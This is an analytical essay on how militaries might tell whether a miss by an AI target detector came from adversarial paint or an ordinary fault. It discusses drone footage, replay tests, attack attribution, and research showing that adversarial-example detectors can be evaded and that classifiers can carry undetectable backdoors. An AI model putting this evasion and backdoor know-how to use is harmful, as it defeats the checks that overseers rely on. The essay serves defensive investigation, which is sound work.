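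The error behind a wrong strike can occur before a camera points at the target. On 28 February 2026 a bomb hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. As news media documented destroyed civilian sites in Iran, critics blamed overreliance on AI. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the LA Times, describes failures in ageing target databases and a missed note that the building was a school. Someone who knew only that an AI-assisted force had hit the wrong building could plausibly have blamed Iranian paint or a detector error.

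### The Lancet that hit a pile of debris

A video of a single failure can fit many explanations. Footage published in late January 2024, for example, shows a Russian Lancet-3, a small drone that searches an area and then dives into a target. The drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and strikes debris.

At that time, Lancet operators' screens often displayed a box that moved with the target and the words "target locked". Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, published in February 2024, points out that viewers cannot tell from video alone whether the software was steering the drone or only marking the target for a person. Early footage of Ukrainian drones was similarly ambiguous. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way into Ukraine's FPV drones* suggests that a simple autopilot holding the drone's last course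 could hit parked targets like those in the videos without a true lock.

The Lancet footage has at least six possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The tracker slid from the vehicle to debris that looked similar | The position of the box and its match score in every frame |
| A detector scored the debris as a vehicle | The scores for both objects in the last frames |
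| A person was steering and made an error | A record of the operator's commands and of whether automatic guidance was on |
| The control link failed and the drone held its last course | The time at which the link failed, followed by straight flight |
| Wind or a mechanical fault pushed the drone aside | Steering commands towards the vehicle while the drone went elsewhere |
| A pattern on the vehicle or the debris misled the software | The pattern itself, and a replay test without it |

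The drone turned late, so it is unlikely to have been simply holding its course. SOFX's *Advancements in autonomous warfare show Russian kamikaze drone targeting with AI* describes the lock shifting from the vehicle to the debris, which fits a tracking error better than wind or a pilot's mistake. A tracking error is also plausible because a target's appearance changes quickly in the last second of a dive, which makes a stored picture of it a poor match. Neither SOFX nor the Institute for the Study of War mentions an unusual pattern on either object.

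Other flights also suggest an ordinary fault. The Institute for the Study of War notes reports of glitches in the Lancet's automatic lock in late 2023 and early 2024. In mid-February 2024, the journalist David Hambling observed that the box and the "target locked" message had been missing from Lancet videos for about two weeks, and concluded that the makers had withdrawn the feature. A fault that led to a withdrawal would probably have affected many flights, mostly against vehicles without special paint.

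Hambling's conclusion is uncertain, because the manufacturer, ZALA, could have changed only the display, or the people posting clips could have chosen different ones. Alexander Kott, former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that the analysis looked right to him, but he doubted that independent confirmation could exist. He is probably right about outsiders, though ZALA should know whether it withdrew the feature.

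If the same footage came from a newer Lancet, a false detection would be a more plausible explanation. SOFX reports that a later version displays the names of vehicle types instead of a general lock message, which suggests that a trained model now identifies the target. www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) promotes the current recognition system with a selection of successful strikes on a tank, two radar stations, pickup trucks and other targets, so it doesn't show how often the system fails.

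### Do adversarial errors look different?

Research provides limited grounds for expecting an attack to leave a trace in the error itself. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial errors and errors on inputs with random noise have the same origin, and gave a geometric explanation.

A picture is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some regions of that space contain the pictures that the model gets wrong. Random noise moves a picture in an arbitrary direction and sometimes lands it in one of those regions. An attacker looks for the nearest one and moves the picture straight there.

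For a simple model whose boundary between right and wrong is flat, the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and noise of that strength typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A model that makes errors on only 1% of noisy copies therefore has an error more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies themselves. Real image models have curved boundaries, but the ones that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this relationship.

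They also plotted slices through the space and found random and adversarial errors in the same connected region. In those slices, the adversarial error differed only in being closer to the original picture. A wartime investigator has no original to compare, because nobody has a picture of the same truck at the same moment without its paint. Paint is also a large, visible change, so closeness would be a poor clue even if such a picture existed.

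Models also make striking errors on pictures that nobody has altered. Despite its title, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) is a study of these ordinary errors. The researchers collected photographs from public websites, removed those that a standard classifier got right, and selected clear pictures from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures, the filter left 8,925, and they kept 80. On the finished set of 7,500 photographs, a different classifier was right about 2% of the time, while people were right about 90% of the time. Ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on the usual test pictures of the same kinds of object.

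The researchers chose the photographs because they were hard for models, so the 2% does not measure how often such errors happen. The results do show that a model can badly misread a scene that is clear to a person, and that different models can fail on the same scene. Unstable output is not a sign of an attack either. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed erratically from frame to frame and included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

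Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a difference that might help distinguish attacks from ordinary errors. In a controlled image problem with almost unlimited training data, ordinary errors tended to fall near the true border between two classes, where people also found the pictures difficult. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. By that standard, missing a large truck in good light is more suspicious than missing one that appears only as a grey smudge.

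When Kindermans and Staats allowed only adversarial pictures that could arise naturally in their problem, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90% and the remaining ones resembled ordinary errors. It is unclear whether a picture of a striped truck would count as natural in this sense. Unlike a picture with altered pixels, it shows a real object in real light, but the training data may contain nothing like it.

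Some newer methods separate attacks from natural faults in the laboratory. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96% accuracy for its attack detector on small pictures with random noise, and concludes that natural faults do not trigger it. *USAD* (2026) compares sets of 50 and 100 pictures. At a 1% false alarm rate on a natural change in the data, its two statistical tests caught more than 99% of the attacked sets.

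These results show that the two kinds of error can sometimes be told apart, but they are less useful for a truck on a road. The attack in the *USAD* test changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, which leaves a different statistical trace from broad painted stripes. Frames from a single pass also show the same truck repeatedly, whereas the laboratory sets contain many different objects. Even an accurate alarm would show only that the pictures were unusual in a way typical of attacks, not that the detector would have found the truck without the paint.

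### How often military systems fail without an attack

A miss is weaker evidence of an attack if the system often misses things anyway. Few miss rates for military systems have been published, and most are old.

York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, relays Bloomberg's figures for Maven, the American image-analysis programme. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same two overall figures for objects in general, so they may not describe tanks alone.

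The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, gives an ordinary explanation for its weakness in snow: the software had not been adapted to snow, tanks or Ukraine when Russia invaded in 2022. American staff then gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The figures reported in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how well Maven performs now.

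An earlier US Air Force test had an even worse result. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in 2021, and Defense One reported his remarks that December in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When the testers switched to a sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence in its answers was about 90%.

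Simpson blamed the training data. A change of viewpoint had hurt the system's performance more than many attackers could with paint, yet its confidence remained high. If an investigator finds a confidently wrong answer in a drone's records, the confidence is therefore not a sign of deception.

The accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain opinions and claims of success, but no error rates for detectors. Euromaidan Press, summarising an article by Hambling, says that developers claimed an 80% hit rate for AI-equipped drones, while the commander of a Ukrainian drone unit reported mixed results. A hit rate also depends on the pilot, the weather and jamming, so the remaining 20% cannot all be counted as detector errors. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that machine vision on small front-line drones was still "raw" and had trouble following moving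 targets.

In March 2026, Manson was similarly negative about American drones, saying that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on them and that algorithms trained on Chinese ships could only sometimes recognise a destroyer. She blamed much of this on late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that year that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". If he is right, camouflage such as nets and branches is still a common cause of misses.

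### How many misses are due to the paint?

A hypothetical example shows how these ordinary failures affect how to interpret a single miss. Suppose a detector misses 30% of plain trucks and 45% of painted ones in the same conditions. Suppose also that paint never helps detection, so the detector would miss any painted truck that it would have missed unpainted.

Out of 100 painted trucks, the detector misses 45. It would have missed 30 of those anyway, so the paint caused the other 15, or one third of the misses. An investigator who picks one of the 45 at random has a two-thirds chance of picking a miss that the paint did not cause, even though the paint raised the number of misses by half.

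Under the same assumption, the paint accounts for most of the misses only if it more than doubles the miss rate. That may be impossible with a weak detector. In snow, Maven reportedly failed to identify about 70% of tanks, so even a pattern that hid every tank from it would have caused only about 30 of every 100 misses.

Details of the encounter can change the answer. For example, an operator might describe a large, sunlit truck at close range, where the detector misses only 5% of plain trucks but 20% of painted ones. Three quarters of the misses of painted trucks in those conditions would be due to the paint. An investigator would still need many other encounters or tests to measure those two rates.

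The one-third figure also depends on the assumption that paint never helps the detector. Bold stripes could make some trucks stand out against trees. Suppose the miss rates are still 30% without paint and 45% with it, but the paint reveals 8 of the 30 trucks that the detector would otherwise have missed. Then only 22 of the 45 misses are ordinary, and 23, just over half, are due to the paint. One third is therefore the lowest share of misses due to paint that fits the two miss rates.

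Paint and ordinary faults can also work together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested ten image classifiers and found that adversarial patches combined with natural noise did more damage than patches alone. Suppose a detector needs a score of 0.5 to find a truck, a plain truck in clear air scores 0.70, and haze and paint each lower the score by 0.12. The detector would still find the truck with either haze or paint, at 0.58, but would miss it with both, at 0.46. Investigators who replayed the scene without the paint would conclude that the paint caused the miss, while removing only the haze would lead them to conclude that the haze did. Both conclusions would be correct, because the miss required both.

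## Could the side whose system failed find the cause in its own records?

Replaying a scene without either the paint or the haze requires the drone's frames and a copy of the model. The side that flew the drone is the most likely to have both, because it knows which software was on board and received whatever video the drone sent back. But much of the other evidence is lost with the drone, and the surviving video is often a compressed copy meant for a person to watch.

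### What survives a flight

A small strike drone destroys itself and its memory on impact, so its own side keeps only the data it received by radio. The radio link often weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings, and jamming can cut it earlier. If software takes over from the pilot for the last 500 metres, a drone flying at 100 km/h steers itself for 18 seconds, and its operators may have no images from that time.

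A miss can leave even less evidence. If a long-range drone fails to detect a painted truck, it flies on and may come down behind enemy lines when its battery runs out. The memory card might survive, but the enemy would have it. Reconnaissance drones are more useful to an investigator because most return with the full recording.

The video that reaches the operator may also differ from what the detector received. A detector on the drone processes frames from the camera, usually shrunk to a fixed size, while the operator gets a compressed copy. Ford and colleagues found that compression can change a model's output, so a developer who runs the model on the received video may get a different result from the drone's. This is much less of a problem when the detector runs on the ground, because it analyses the streamed video, and the developer can test the model on the same video if somebody saved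 it.

Detection software normally discards low-scoring candidate boxes before it passes on its results, so a score of 0.38 is lost within a fraction of a second unless a developer has set the software to keep it. Storing the scores would take little space. A hundred boxes per frame, with six four-byte numbers each, take up 2.4 kilobytes, or about 86 megabytes for a 20-minute flight at 30 frames a second.

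The developer can recalculate the scores if it has the original frames, the exact model, the confidence threshold, the image size and the tracker's settings. A record of the model version may therefore be more useful than a log of scores. Developers retrain their models often, so two crews in the same unit could be flying different versions in the same week.

### Ukraine's video archives

The best-known collection of drone video from the war belongs to OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers feeds from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that it had collected two million hours of video since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). According to dev.ua, the system covers both reconnaissance and strike drones, and Dmitriev also advises Ukraine's defence ministry.

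OCHI was taking in about 6 terabytes of new footage a day in late 2024, according to DroneXL (2024). Its two million hours of footage since early 2022 average roughly 2,000 hours a day. If crews were still recording at that rate, each hour took up about 3 gigabytes. Uncompressed full-HD video at 30 frames a second would need about 670 gigabytes an hour. Many drone cameras have a lower resolution, but compression must still have removed most of the original data.

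An archive like this could well contain video of a striped truck passing under a drone, perhaps also filmed by a second drone. If the crew's screen showed the detector's boxes and the feed included them, a viewer could see that the truck had no box. The video would not normally show the score the detector gave the truck or the model version.

Finding the right clip is also difficult. One person watching eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 1,000 years to get through two million hours of footage. An investigator could search with recognition software instead, but a model fooled by the paint could miss the trucks in question. It would be safer to search by place and date, or to train a model to look for the stripes.

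Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI, holds a smaller but better-organised collection. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, describes more than five million frames, although its headline says videos. The collection includes labelled footage of tanks, artillery, infantry and other targets, some of it from thermal cameras. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, referred to millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

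Developers can use the labels to find suspicious misses by running a model on every frame with a labelled truck, listing the trucks it missed, and checking whether painted ones appear on the list unusually often. This would test their current model, which may not be the one that was on the aircraft when the camera recorded the frame. Fakti.bg does not mention stored detector scores or model versions. It quotes the head of one company that used the platform as claiming a false-signal rate below 5% during training, but that appears to refer to false alarms rather than missed trucks.

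Five million frames would be only about 46 hours of continuous video, so the collection is a small selection of the war's footage. It is unlikely to include a frame in which neither the software nor a tired analyst noticed the truck.

About 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform, and up to 12 British ones are due to join. Mukhina (2026) explains in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that the British companies can train models on the data, but it stays inside Ukraine's protected system. A British developer might discover that its model fails on striped trucks but be unable to take the frames out of the system for anyone else to check.

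Access to other footage is growing too. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users has gained more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage. Russia's defence ministry has built a service that gives its own drone developers data on the combat use of drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. Both sides therefore probably have many pictures of the other's vehicles, including any with unusual paint.

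### The replay test, step by step

If the frames and the model have survived, a developer can run a replay test as follows.

1. Collect the frames, the exact model version, the threshold, and the settings for image size and tracking.
2. Run the model on the untouched frames. It should miss the truck again. If it finds the truck, the recording or the software differs from what was on the drone, and the test cannot explain the original miss.
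3. Outline the suspected pattern in every frame. That means 120 outlines for four seconds of video.
4. Fill each outline with ordinary paint, keeping the shadows, dirt and blur of the original.
5. Run the model on the edited frames. Compare the scores frame by frame, and check whether the tracker would now have followed the truck.
6. Repeat the test with other fillings and with control edits.

The fourth step is the most likely to mislead, because nobody knows exactly how that truck would have looked without the pattern. Digitally filling in the pattern with smooth color can leave sharp edges or remove the grain seen in the surrounding video, and the model may react to those changes. A clean green truck may also look more like the training images than any real truck on that road did.

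A useful control is to erase the stripes and then redraw them. If the score changes, the editing itself must have changed it. These made-up scores for one frame, with a threshold of 0.5, show how much the score can depend on what replaces the erased stripes.

| Version of the frame | Truck's score |
|---|---|
| Original, with stripes | 0.38 |
| Stripes erased and drawn back in | 0.47 |
| Stripes replaced with clean green paint | 0.66 |
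| Stripes replaced with muddy green paint copied from another truck | 0.52 |

The editing alone raised the score by 0.09, so an investigator who tried only clean green paint would attribute too much of the 0.28 rise to the stripes. With muddy paint, which may be closer to how the truck would have looked without the stripes, the score was only 0.05 above the control. That score still crossed the threshold, but by so little that a slightly different filling could reverse the result.

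The army could avoid digital editing by running a field trial, in which it paints the pattern on one of two similar trucks and flies the same drone over both. However, it could not recreate the light, dust and angle of the original flight.

Research on digital attacks has measured an example of the filling problem. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the original picture from one that an attacker had altered slightly. They first trained a network only to match the original pixels, and the classifier gave the restored picture the same label as the original just 42.8% of the time.

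A second network, trained to preserve the classifier's answers as well, recovered the original label 85.7% of the time, even though its images differed more from the originals in their pixel values. A model can therefore misclassify an edited frame that looks right to a person.

The better method has its own risk in a replay test. It is trained to produce pictures that a classifier labels the same way as the originals, so it might also sharpen a truck that the detector had missed because of haze. An investigator would have to check for this using hazy pictures of plain trucks. The method's success rate fell to 36.3% when the attacker knew about it and designed the attack around it.

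### Can an image reveal how an attacker made the pattern?

Gong and colleagues' work was part of Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *RED* page, the programme aimed to automatically recover the "toolchains" behind attacks (the tools and processes that produced them), partly to help identify the attacker. It also covered falsified video, audio and text. The programme was to begin with algorithms that identify toolchains and then build large databases of them, according to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020).

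Early results were promising for small digital changes. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) used statistics of neighbouring pixels to identify attack settings. They believed theirs was the first method to attribute attacks computed from a model's gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the model's answer.

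For the DARPA-funded paper *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023), Nicholson and Emanuele trained a network to distinguish 17 kinds of attack: four methods at four strengths each, plus an adversarial patch. When given the exact change the attacker had made to each picture, the network identified the method and strength 99.4% of the time.

In a real case, the defender has only the altered picture. Nicholson and Emanuele therefore compressed each altered picture and subtracted the result from the uncompressed version to get a rough estimate of the attacker's change. Accuracy was 85% with this estimate and 55% with the altered picture alone. They did not test attacks designed to hide their origin.

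Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, looked instead for traces of the model the attacker used to compute the change. They built 135 image classifiers with different designs, attacked them in seven ways, and trained another network to infer three or four traits of each classifier from the attacks on it. The table compares both sets of results. Its results for model traits cover classifiers of one basic design, with three traits that had three options each.

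| What the network had to identify | From the exact change | From an estimate of it | From the altered picture | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack method and strength | 99% | 85% | 55% | 6% |
| Model traits, PGD attack (repeated small steps) | 95% | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| Model traits, CW attack (searches for a very small change) | 97% | 64% | 35% | 33% |
| Model traits, Square attack (random search) | 44% | 44% | 39% | 33% |

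The network did barely better than guessing when it had only the altered picture from a CW attack. It also did poorly on types of attack missing from its training data. An army investigating an unfamiliar enemy technique would face both problems.

Yao and colleagues also found that attacks which worked on many different models revealed less about the model the attacker had used. An army that has to compute its pattern on a stand-in for the enemy's detector needs this kind of attack. The patterns most likely to work in war may therefore be among the hardest to trace.

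These methods mainly provide evidence for the first of the four facts. If a photograph of a truck's paint matched the output of known attack software, that would strongly suggest that someone had designed the paint to fool a model, but it would not show that the pattern caused a particular miss. Nearly all of the RED experiments also made small, direct changes to pixel values, whereas a camera records paint from a distance, through dirt and in changing light. One of Nicholson and Emanuele's 17 classes is a patch, which is closer to paint, but they also added it to the picture digitally.

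DARPA later turned to testing whole military systems. In a briefing for its SABER programme, DARPA (2025) described the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as unknown and stated that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". In the programme, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, is meant to combine physical changes, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare.

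The statement suggests that five years after announcing RED, DARPA had no battlefield example it was willing to cite. However, an agency launching such a programme has some reason to stress how little is known, and a public briefing would leave out secret cases. A red-team exercise could produce complete records, since one organisation would control both the attack and the target.

### Why subtle changes are hard to detect

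An army could try to avoid this investigation by running software that flags altered images in its files. Researchers have proposed many such detectors, but attackers who know about them can often evade them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and defeated them all. They considered attackers who don't know a detector is in use, attackers who know its type but not its exact parameters, and attackers who know everything about it. Even against attackers unaware of the detector, six of the ten were significantly less effective than their designers believed.

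One defence was a classifier of handwritten digits trained to put altered pictures in an extra class. It caught 98.5% of attacks by people who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then made their attack avoid the extra class too. It succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture was only about 10% larger than without the defence.

On small colour photographs, this defence and a similar one could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of unaltered pictures. If an army used such a defence on 1,000 pictures, 10 of which an enemy had altered, it would flag about 7 altered pictures and 396 unaltered ones, which would help an investigator very little.

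*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubting claims about alarms. Tramèr uses "detector" for a classifier that can also reject a suspicious picture, but we call it an "alarm" here to avoid confusion with object detectors. Let ε be the largest change an attacker may make, such as the most that any pixel value may shift. An alarm is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every change up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the picture.

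Tramèr proved that anyone with such an alarm could build a classifier that gets the right label, with no option to reject, for every change up to ε/2. The construction works like this:

1. An attacker changes a picture x by at most ε/2, which produces x′.
2. The classifier runs the alarm on x′. If the alarm accepts x′, the classifier uses the alarm's label, which is right because x′ is well within ε of x.
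3. If the alarm rejects x′, the classifier searches the pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the alarm accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is that close.
4. Any picture that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. The alarm's guarantee applies there, so the label is correct.

If the alarm meets the standard for only 75% of pictures, the new classifier is robust for at least 75% of them. But Tramèr calls the classifier inefficient because the search in step 3 could take an impractical amount of computing. The proof also requires a guarantee against every change up to ε, not just a few known attacks, and a true measure of distance, in which going from x to a third picture through x′ is never shorter than going straight there.

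The proof leaves good alarms possible, but it shows that anyone who claims to have a very good one is also implicitly claiming to have a very good, though slow, classifier. Researchers have found robust classifiers hard to build, and Tramèr gives some evidence that the obstacle is a shortage of training data rather than computing power, though he acknowledges that this is not settled.

When he checked 14 published alarms, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One alarm was said to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies that a classifier could reach 75% at 1.45. The best known figure at that distance was 30%. The main explanation was that most designers had tested their alarms only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapted to the alarm. Likewise, an army can apply the high 2026 figures for *USAD* and *Provable Adversarial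 Detection* to its own records only if the enemy's attacks resemble the ones in those tests.

### Why bold paint is a different problem

Subtle pixel changes are mainly a danger where an attacker can alter the image data, for example by tampering with stored satellite pictures or an unprotected video stream. A pattern on a truck has to work despite distance, dust and a small camera, so it usually needs to be large and strong. A person can then see it in the recording even if no automated alarm went off.

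Tramèr's proof does not cover this kind of change. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which is not a true distance. Two patches in opposite corners of an image do not combine into a single patch of twice the size, so the proof's step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε fails. Paint that covers most of a truck raises the same problem.

An analyst can spot the stripes in seconds, but needs the frames, the model and a careful replay to show that they had any effect. A subtle digital change is harder to notice, but its effect is easier to show if the army has an untouched copy of the picture, because it can run the model on both versions and compare the results.

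### Flaws planted in the model itself

The cause may also lie in the model. If an attacker had poisoned the training data so that the detector missed trucks with a yellow triangle on the bonnet, the army's recorded frames might show the triangle. If analysts edited it out and reran the frames, the detector would find the truck again. But they still could not tell whether somebody had planted the weakness or the model had picked it up by accident because it was trained on too few pictures of yellow markings.

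The developer could investigate further with old model versions and a record of when each batch of training images arrived. If the weakness first appeared after one batch from social media and disappeared when the developer retrained without that batch, the batch would be the likely source. Somebody would still have to show that whoever made the images intended the effect.

An attacker who trains the model can hide a flaw more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The altered model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. Without the key, someone who can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs has no practical way to find where it differs from the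 original.

They also gave a stronger result for a family of learning methods that build models from random features of the data. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even a person with the complete model and its training data could not detect the backdoor. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that experts widely rely on but have not proved.

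An army that buys a model, or adapts one that a stranger trained, therefore cannot be sure that an inspection would find every planted flaw. But the stronger result does not extend to the deep networks usually used to recognise trucks. A signature also needs exact data, which would be hard to recover from a truck's paint through haze, blur and a moving camera. A backdoor of this kind seems more plausible in a system that receives image files from outside.

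A recording could also help, because the proofs apply to someone who looks for the backdoor without having seen it used. If the army kept the input that triggered the backdoor, the developer could reproduce the failure and study it, although the failure might look like an ordinary error.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

An accident during the invasion of Iraq shows how much evidence a full inquiry can require, even when the system involved uses no machine learning. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software classified targets by fixed rules. A British board of inquiry examined the loss, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary of its findings in May 2004.

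The battery's screen had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The board traced this to the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. It concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Because the criteria were written down, investigators could compare the aircraft's flight path with them. A trained detector has no written criteria to check, so its developers would have to run it again on the recorded input.

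The wrong classification was only part of the explanation. The battery had tried to identify the aircraft electronically and received no reply. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's identification equipment had answered any query during the mission, and thought a power failure was the likely reason. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system, and had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms.

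The board needed evidence about the software's rules, the battery's screen, its crew's training and the aircraft's maintenance to establish all this. It could study both the battery and the aircraft because Britain and the United States were allies, unlike the two sides in the painted-truck case.

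## How many encounters would show that a pattern works?

The Tornado inquiry explained a single event. An army with less evidence can compare many events instead, and it needs to know only whether each truck had the pattern and whether the detector found it. If the detector misses patterned trucks clearly more often than plain ones in the same conditions, the pattern probably works, even if nobody can say which misses it caused.

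### Counting the encounters

The earlier one-third figure came from miss rates of 30% for plain trucks and 45% for painted ones. At those rates, an analyst would expect about 6 misses in 20 encounters with plain trucks and 9 in 20 with painted ones. The three extra misses could easily be luck. The 95% margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 30 percentage points either way, so the result would fit any effect from lowering the miss rate by 15 points to raising it by 45.

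A standard formula gives the number of encounters needed with each kind of truck:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the miss rate for plain trucks and p₂ the miss rate for painted ones. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect when the paint has none to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For miss rates of 30% and 45%, the formula gives 2.8² × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.15², or about 160.

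| Miss rate, plain trucks | Miss rate, painted trucks | Encounters needed with each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 160 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 30% | 35% | about 1,370 |

A pattern's effect is easier to see against a good detector, because there are fewer ordinary misses to hide it. A weak pattern is much harder to assess, since an effect one third as large takes almost nine times as many encounters to show.

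Painted trucks will probably be scarcer than plain ones, and observing more plain trucks only partly makes up for that. With ten plain trucks for every painted one, the first comparison in the table would still need 94 painted trucks, and no number of plain trucks would bring that below 87. The encounters also have to be independent. The 120 frames from one four-second pass count as one encounter, and five trucks driving together through the same haze count as fewer than five.

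### What spoils the comparison in war

The formula assumes that painted and plain trucks differ only in their paint, but in war they may also use different roads. Suppose the paint has no effect, and the detector misses 20% of all trucks on an open highway and 50% on a road lined with trees. If 80 of 100 painted trucks take the tree-lined road, the detector misses 44 of the 100. If 30 of 100 plain trucks take it, the detector misses 29. The records would show a miss rate 15 points higher for painted trucks, entirely because of the roads, and collecting more records would make the paint's apparent effect look more certain.

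An analyst who knows which road each truck took can compare trucks on the same road. That comparison doesn't account for differences nobody recorded, such as dust, or whether a unit painted its trucks because it was already losing so many.

Operators cause a different problem because they can override the software, as Fast Company (2026) points out. Suppose the detector misses 45 of 100 painted trucks, but operators notice the conspicuous stripes and attack 35 of those 45 by hand. It misses only 30 of 100 plain trucks, but operators attack just 10 of those. If every attack succeeds, 10 painted trucks escape and 20 plain ones do. An analyst with only the strike records might correctly infer that the paint is bad for trucks, but wouldn't see that it fools the detector.

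The pattern's effect may also change before enough encounters have been counted. If drones with recognition software met 10 painted trucks a week, reaching 160 encounters would take 16 weeks. Developers might retrain the model after five weeks and remove the effect completely. The average rise over the whole period would then be about 5 points, which takes well over a thousand encounters to detect. Changing the pattern halfway through would make the effect similarly hard to detect.

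A truck that neither the software nor a person noticed never enters the records, which can make the pattern look less or more effective than it is. If people reviewing the video spot only a third of the trucks that the detector missed, the recorded miss rate falls from 45% to about 21% for painted trucks and from 30% to about 13% for unpainted ones, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. But if the stripes help reviewers spot two thirds of the missed painted trucks, and they still spot only a third of the missed unpainted ones, the gap grows to about 23 points.

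### Britain's dazzle ships

Britain faced most of these problems with its dazzle ships in the First World War. It painted some 4,000 merchant ships and 400 naval vessels in dazzle patterns, according to *John Graham Kerr and the Early Development of Ship Camouflage* (Murphy and Bellamy, 2009). A submarine commander had to aim his torpedo ahead of a moving ship. Norman Wilkinson, the artist who ran the scheme, wanted to mislead him about the ship's course, preferably early enough that he took up a poor firing position.

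The dazzle scheme grew before anyone had tested it properly. On 23 May 1917 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, ordered a dazzle design for one storeship. It ordered paint for fifty more ships before it knew whether the first design worked, and later extended the order to all merchant ships over 150 feet long.

Raven reproduces an early report from HMS *Mischief* in *The Development of Naval Camouflage 1914 – 1945*. The *Mischief* met a line of eight ships in the Firth of Clyde in October 1917. The sixth had dazzle paint and seemed to be steering a different course from the others. The *Mischief*'s officers could not agree on her course to within 45 degrees, although she was following the rest of the line. They could compare her with the other ships, which makes this better evidence than most anecdotes. But they were not looking through a submarine's periscope, and one sighting does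 not show how often torpedoes missed.

In April 1918 one of the Admiralty's chiefs wrote that it was hardly possible to judge the value of dazzle painting in war conditions. He proposed that a small committee, including the Director of Statistics, study the results every month, according to Warships Research's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026). In a talk that same month, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, a British naval officer said that submarines had sunk 28 ships in a week and attacked 19 others without success. He said of the failed attacks, "It may be painting and it may not."

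The committee started too late to get a good comparison. Raven writes that by early 1918 almost every ocean-going British merchant ship had dazzle paint. The ships still in plain colours were probably unusual, if only because they were small. Each dazzle ship also had its own design, so results could not accumulate for any single pattern.

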